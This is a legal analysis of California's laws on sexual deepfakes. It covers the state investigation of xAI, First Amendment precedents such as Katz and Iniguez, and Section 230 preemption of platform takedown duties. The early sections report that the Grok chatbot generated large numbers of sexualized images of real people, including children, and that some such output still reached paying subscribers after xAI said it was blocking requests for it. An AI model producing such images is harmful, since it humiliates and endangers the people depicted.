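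California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of X and xAI on 14 January 2026, as The Markup's *California investigates Elon Musk's AI company after avalanche of complaints* (2026) reported. Two days later he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) lists the laws he believed the company was violating. They include Penal Code section 647(j)(4), which contains the deepfake clause, as well as Civil Code section 1708.86, the child pornography laws and the UCL, but not SB 981.

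The most likely reason is that Bonta objected mainly to the creation of the images. SB 981's duties begin only when a depicted person reports a post, so a platform can meet every deadline while its own chatbot produces thousands of new fakes.

Still, part of the Grok episode looks like the problem SB 981 was meant to solve. Almost 30% of the images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found were still on X a week or more after someone had flagged them, and many that were removed remained available at other web addresses. But a campaign group's report does not trigger SB 981, because the group is not the person depicted. To build a case, Bonta would need Californians who had reported images of themselves and whose reports X had mishandled.

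AB 621 is also difficult to apply to Grok. Grok is a general chatbot, so xAI could deny that its primary purpose is to create sexual deepfakes. Bonta would then have to prove what the company knew without the help of the law's presumptions. The law took effect only in January 2026, after the first wave of images, and it covers nudity and sexual conduct, while many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis or other minimal clothing. Bonta's office cited an analysis of 20,000 images from the week after Christmas in which more than half showed people in minimal clothing, but that figure does not show how many met the legal definition of nude.

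In February Bonta said his office was still in talks with xAI and wanted confirmation that the conduct had stopped. In an interview for Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), he complained that the company still let paying subscribers generate some sexualized content. xAI had said in January it was blocking requests for sexualized images of real people.

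Other states went to court first. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. By then SpaceX owned X and xAI, and xAI had become SpaceX Super Intelligence. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that both states relied on consumer protection laws. They argue that the companies launched Grok without adequate safeguards. *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), from Oregon's justice department, says the states also accuse the companies of promoting both X and Grok as safe. The company replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections.

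Bonta could try a similar argument, since the UCL also covers misleading advertising. He would then not have to show that each image met the definition in a deepfake law. His office is evidently willing to sue a large AI company, since it sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents on 15 November (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Eight days later, Barmann wrote that he knew of no update on California's Grok investigation since January (*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). He overlooked Bonta's February interview, but no lawsuit or settlement had become public by early December.

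## Are the laws compatible with free speech and federal platform law?

SB 926's deepfake clause would probably survive a First Amendment challenge to the clause as a whole, though a defendant with an unusual case, such as a satirist, might still win. SB 981 is more vulnerable because Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, largely prevents states from ordering posts taken down. In August 2025, a federal judge relied on Section 230 to block a California law that worked much like SB 981.

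### Why a fake nude is protected speech

The First Amendment protects pictures as well as words, and courts are most suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. The deepfake clause does this, since a prosecutor has to look at what an image shows to tell whether it is illegal. Indiana defended its revenge porn law by arguing that the crime lay in how a person got and published an image. Justice Massa (2022) rejected that argument for the Indiana Supreme Court in *State v. Katz* because the law covered only images of nudity and sex.

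The First Amendment does not protect obscene material, but many sexual deepfakes are not legally obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it appeals to a shameful or morbid interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The consent of the person depicted is not part of the test. Massa concluded that a secretly filmed video of oral sex was not obscene, so a nudify app's picture of a woman simply standing is very unlikely to qualify.

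A content-based law has to pass strict scrutiny, which laws rarely do. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest.

A defendant whose own image is not protected speech can also argue overbreadth, and escape conviction by showing that the law would punish a substantial amount of other people's protected speech. Courts call this doctrine "strong medicine" and weigh a law's improper uses against its proper ones. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, repeated that people who attack a whole law on free speech grounds "must clear a high bar". EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) describes that case, which concerned California's design rules for online services that children use.

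### How far *People v. Iniguez* goes

Noe Iniguez was the first person convicted under California's revenge porn law and received a year in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Revenge porn’ conviction is a first under California law* (2014). In 2014 a topless photo of his ex-girlfriend appeared under a false name on her employer's Facebook page. Iniguez had taken it while they were dating, and they had agreed to keep it private.

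Iniguez argued on appeal that the law was vague and overbroad. Judge Ricciardulli, writing for the court in 2016, upheld it. The law applied only to people who intended to cause serious emotional distress, so it did not cover mistakes or accidents. It also covered only images that both people understood to be private. The court assumed, without deciding, that Iniguez had a free speech right to post the photo, and still found the law narrow enough.

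The deepfake clause has neither limit, and someone who merely should have foreseen the distress can be guilty. The privacy requirement was half of the court's reasoning, so the Assembly Public Safety Committee's staff understated the change when they wrote that the bill "simply tracks" the revenge porn statute except that the victim need not know about the image. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted that passage.

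*Iniguez* doesn't settle whether even the current revenge porn offense is constitutional, because the Legislature has since removed the intent requirement from that offense too. Higher California courts also don't have to follow the decision, since it comes from the appellate division of a county trial court.

The court's view that stopping people from deliberately causing serious distress with intimate photos is a "compelling need of society" does carry over to deepfakes. It covers a man who makes a fake nude to punish his ex-girlfriend, but not one who thought he was making a harmless joke. The latter could also cite *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state can't punish threats unless the speaker was at least reckless about how people would take them.

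### The case for the deepfake clause

*Katz* is more useful to California. Prosecutors accused Conner Katz of secretly filming his girlfriend during oral sex and sending the video to an ex-girlfriend on Snapchat. The Indiana Supreme Court treated the video as protected speech, applied strict scrutiny and still upheld the law. It found that the law served a compelling interest in privacy and was narrow because of its precise definitions, exceptions and mental element. Indiana had to prove only that Katz knew or should have known that his girlfriend didn't consent, a standard much like California's.

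As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out, the court in *Katz* also noted that no state's revenge porn statute had ultimately been struck down. Lower appeals courts in Minnesota and Texas had ruled against their states' statutes, but higher courts reversed them. The Minnesota decision, *State v. Casillas*, also applied strict scrutiny, according to Justia's summary.

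But *Katz* was about a real video. Indiana's law covered only images that the person depicted had taken and sent to the defendant, or that the defendant had taken in that person's presence. Massa compared the harm to a doctor or bank leaking private records. A nudify app doesn't leak private images, because it generates a fake body. California would therefore have to rely on a somewhat different interest, protecting people from false and degrading sexual pictures of themselves. That interest is closer to the one behind defamation suits, which the law has long allowed.

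The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky argued for such an interest when he supported SB 564, the failed 2019 bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted his argument that speech on purely private matters gets weaker protection, and that the damage to victims' reputations and livelihoods justifies regulating it. He was advocating for a bill, and no court had adopted his view of it. Still, the argument is convincing when the victim is a classmate or colleague, whose body is a private matter, though less convincing when the victim is a politician.

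The Legislature also fixed the worst problems in the first draft. In April 2024, staff of the Senate Committee on Public Safety warned that the bill might be overbroad because it covered images that nobody would believe. They added that many victims were celebrities, and that a law punishing falsehoods about public figures would probably have to require "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the material was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The realism requirement deals with the first concern. The word "creates" largely deals with the second, since a person who makes a fake knows it is fake. The clause also requires real distress and exempts matters of public concern.

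A defendant's best remaining argument on tailoring may be that victims could already sue under Civil Code section 1708.86. The court in *Katz* dismissed a similar argument, calling criminal punishment a "vital deterrent" and civil lawsuits unrealistic. It cited a survey in which people who admitted sharing intimate images without consent named imprisonment, a felony charge and sex offender registration as the strongest deterrents. California's clause threatens only imprisonment, so the survey supports it less well.

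The defendant might also make a weaker argument, that California can't be serious about the harm if its law exempts minors and probably people who merely forward a fake. But a law doesn't have to be "perfectly tailored" to pass strict scrutiny, and both gaps mean this one restricts less speech.

### The ruling against AB 2839

Opponents of the clause could also cite *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a federal judge ruled against AB 2839, a 2024 California law on election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls had made a parody campaign video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire", and Newsom denounced it. Kohls sued minutes after Newsom signed the law, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

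In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections. But he found AB 2839 much too broad and barred the state from enforcing it against Kohls and two other plaintiffs. SB 926 and SB 981 differ from AB 2839 in most of the ways that mattered to him.

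| | AB 2839 | Deepfake clause |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Deceptive media about candidates, officials and voting | Realistic fake nude or sexual images |
| Harm | "Reasonably likely" harm to a candidate or to confidence in the result | Serious distress that the person depicted actually suffers |
| Who can bring a case | The government and almost anyone who receives the material | A prosecutor |
| Parody | Allowed if it carries a prescribed label | No label rule; exempt if unrealistic or a matter of public concern |

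Mendez stressed that traditional exceptions to free speech usually require proof of actual harm, which AB 2839 did not. He also found the law vague, because people can disagree about whether a video will hurt or help a candidate. It is much easier to decide whether a picture shows a bare breast.

Mendez suggested that California answer election fakes with fact-checking and more speech. That may work for a false claim about a candidate, but a woman in a fake nude is humiliated even if every viewer reads a note saying that the body isn't hers. Mendez also wrote that privacy and defamation law already gave people a remedy for damaging fakes, which could help a defendant and is hard to reconcile with the Indiana court's low opinion of civil lawsuits.

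### Satire and labeled fakes

Most satire is safe because nobody would mistake it for a real image. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court threw out an award for emotional distress over the magazine's mock advertisement, in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother. The Court held that a public figure's hurt feelings alone do not justify damages. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's staff described this as a defamation case, but the award was for distress, which makes the ruling more relevant here because the deepfake clause also depends on distress.

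Lifelike satire is a harder case. Suppose an artist mocks a governor's budget with an AI video of him walking naked through the Capitol, like the emperor in the fairy tale. If the video looks real and the governor is seriously distressed, it could meet every element of the crime. Mendez found that viewers had believed AI parodies of politicians were real.

The artist would rely on the public-concern exception. The governor's fame wouldn't be enough to qualify, but a joke about his budget probably would be. Massa discussed a similar problem, the possible prosecution of someone who gave the press sexual photos of the politician Anthony Weiner. He said that such a defendant could raise the First Amendment in his own case, and that the possibility of such a prosecution didn't justify striking down the law for everyone. A California court would probably take the same approach, which would protect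 the artist in the end, but perhaps only after an arrest.

If openly labeling a fake as AI-made takes it outside the clause, the law is easier to defend because it punishes only deception. But it would also leave many victims unprotected. A girl suffers when boys pass around a nudified picture of her at school, even though they usually know it is fake.

If the law applies even to deepfakes labeled as fake, California can't justify it as a ban on deception. The state would have to persuade a court that sexual humiliation through someone's likeness is reason enough to punish speech. That argument should succeed for a private victim, given the weight *Katz* gave to sexual privacy, but neither *Katz* nor *Iniguez* held that such humiliation is enough.

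### Free speech objections to SB 981

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made three free speech objections to SB 981. EFF called the definition of covered material vague, because the definition depended on what the person reporting an image thought a "reasonable person" would see. It objected that platforms had to hide a post before deciding whether the report was right. It also predicted that platforms would remove lawful posts with little investigation, because leaving up a post that the law covered could expose them to a lawsuit.

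The vagueness objection fits the April draft better than the final law, which no longer depends on what the reporting person believes. The final law uses a reasonable-person standard, which courts apply routinely.

EFF's other two objections are stronger. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff conceded that hiding posts "based solely on a report" would probably block some protected speech, at least for a time. An adult performer's consensual video could be hidden for weeks because someone falsely claimed to be the person in it.

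Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that preventing severe psychological trauma was unquestionably a compelling interest. They considered the bill narrow because it covered only certain sexual images, on the kind of service where such images spread fastest. Because courts had upheld revenge porn laws, the staff saw no strong reason to expect a different result for deepfakes. They still advised Wahab to consider expressly limiting the bill to highly realistic images.

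The comparison with revenge porn laws is limited because the state had to prove its case in *Katz* before punishing anyone, whereas SB 981 restricts a post before anyone has found anything wrong with it. The law would have been easier to defend if it had set a firm deadline for the review and given the person who posted the image a right of reply.

Snap and TechNet still supported the bill. In its letter, Snap said it already reviewed reports and matched images against digital fingerprints that victims submit through StopNCII, a nonprofit service. The committee's staff suggested that this might explain the support, since the bill required little that such companies weren't already doing. Another critic, Oakland Privacy, agreed to become neutral after Wahab accepted amendments. A platform less willing to comply could still sue.

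### Why Section 230 is the bigger threat

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after two court decisions suggested that an online service could become liable for users' posts by moderating them. Under the law, a service can't be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it isn't liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. States can't impose liability that is inconsistent with either protection.

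The Ninth Circuit's leading case, *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), resembles the situation SB 981 was written for. A woman sued Yahoo for leaving up fake profiles that her ex-boyfriend had posted with nude photos of her. The court barred her negligence claim because deciding whether to remove material is what a publisher does, but it let her pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken a specific promise to remove the profiles.

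SB 981's removal duty looks much more like the claim that failed. EFF argued that any platform that seemed to break the bill would face a lawsuit, even though the bill itself imposed no civil liability. Assembly committee staff wrote that this argument "has merit", and Senate Judiciary Committee staff had already predicted a legal challenge.

California could argue that SB 981 regulates how a platform handles complaints, which is the platform's own conduct. This argument is fairly strong for the duties to confirm a report and send an update, since a company can do both without changing what it publishes, but it is weak for the duties to hide and remove posts.

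The state would have a better argument if the platform's own AI had made the image. Section 230 covers only information from "another" provider, and X could have trouble arguing that a picture Grok generated came from someone else, although it would reply that a user had asked for it. The federal Take It Down Act doesn't face this conflict, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state and local laws, and Congress can impose duties that California can't.

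### What the AB 2655 ruling means for SB 981

The litigation over AB 2655, the companion to AB 2839, tested these arguments. The law required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, within 72 hours according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. X Corp. and the video site Rumble challenged it alongside Kohls.

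Mendez ruled for them on 5 August 2025. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) declared that Section 230 overrode the law, and it barred the state from enforcing any of the law against the two companies. Mendez didn't rule on their First Amendment claims.

The differences between sexual and political images do little to help SB 981 survive a Section 230 challenge. Section 230 has no exception for state laws on sexual deepfakes, however serious the harm, and SB 981, like the political deepfake law in the ruling, requires a platform to act on a report about a user's post. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but it already protects X from that law, and X would be an obvious target for a case under SB 981.

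The ruling also suggests that SB 981's reporting duties may not survive on their own. Mendez said of AB 2655, "No parts of the statute are severable because the entire statute is preempted," as Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reported. California courts will keep part of a law if it is complete in itself and the Legislature would have wanted it without the rest. SB 981's duties to confirm receipt of reports and update victims could operate alone, but it is doubtful that legislators would have passed them without also requiring platforms to take the images down.

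California appealed on 19 September 2025. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026 and its opponents answered on 11 March, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's page. The opponents defended the Section 230 ruling and argued that AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment by interfering with how platforms moderate content. A Ninth Circuit decision in their favor on Section 230 would bind federal trial judges in California and make SB 981's removal duty very hard to defend.

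Another Ninth Circuit ruling, *California v. Meta*, helps the state. The panel held that a platform can't immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity, according to EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026). If Bonta sued X in federal court under SB 981 and the judge let the case proceed, X might have to turn over its records of victims' reports long before an appeals court decided whether the law was valid.
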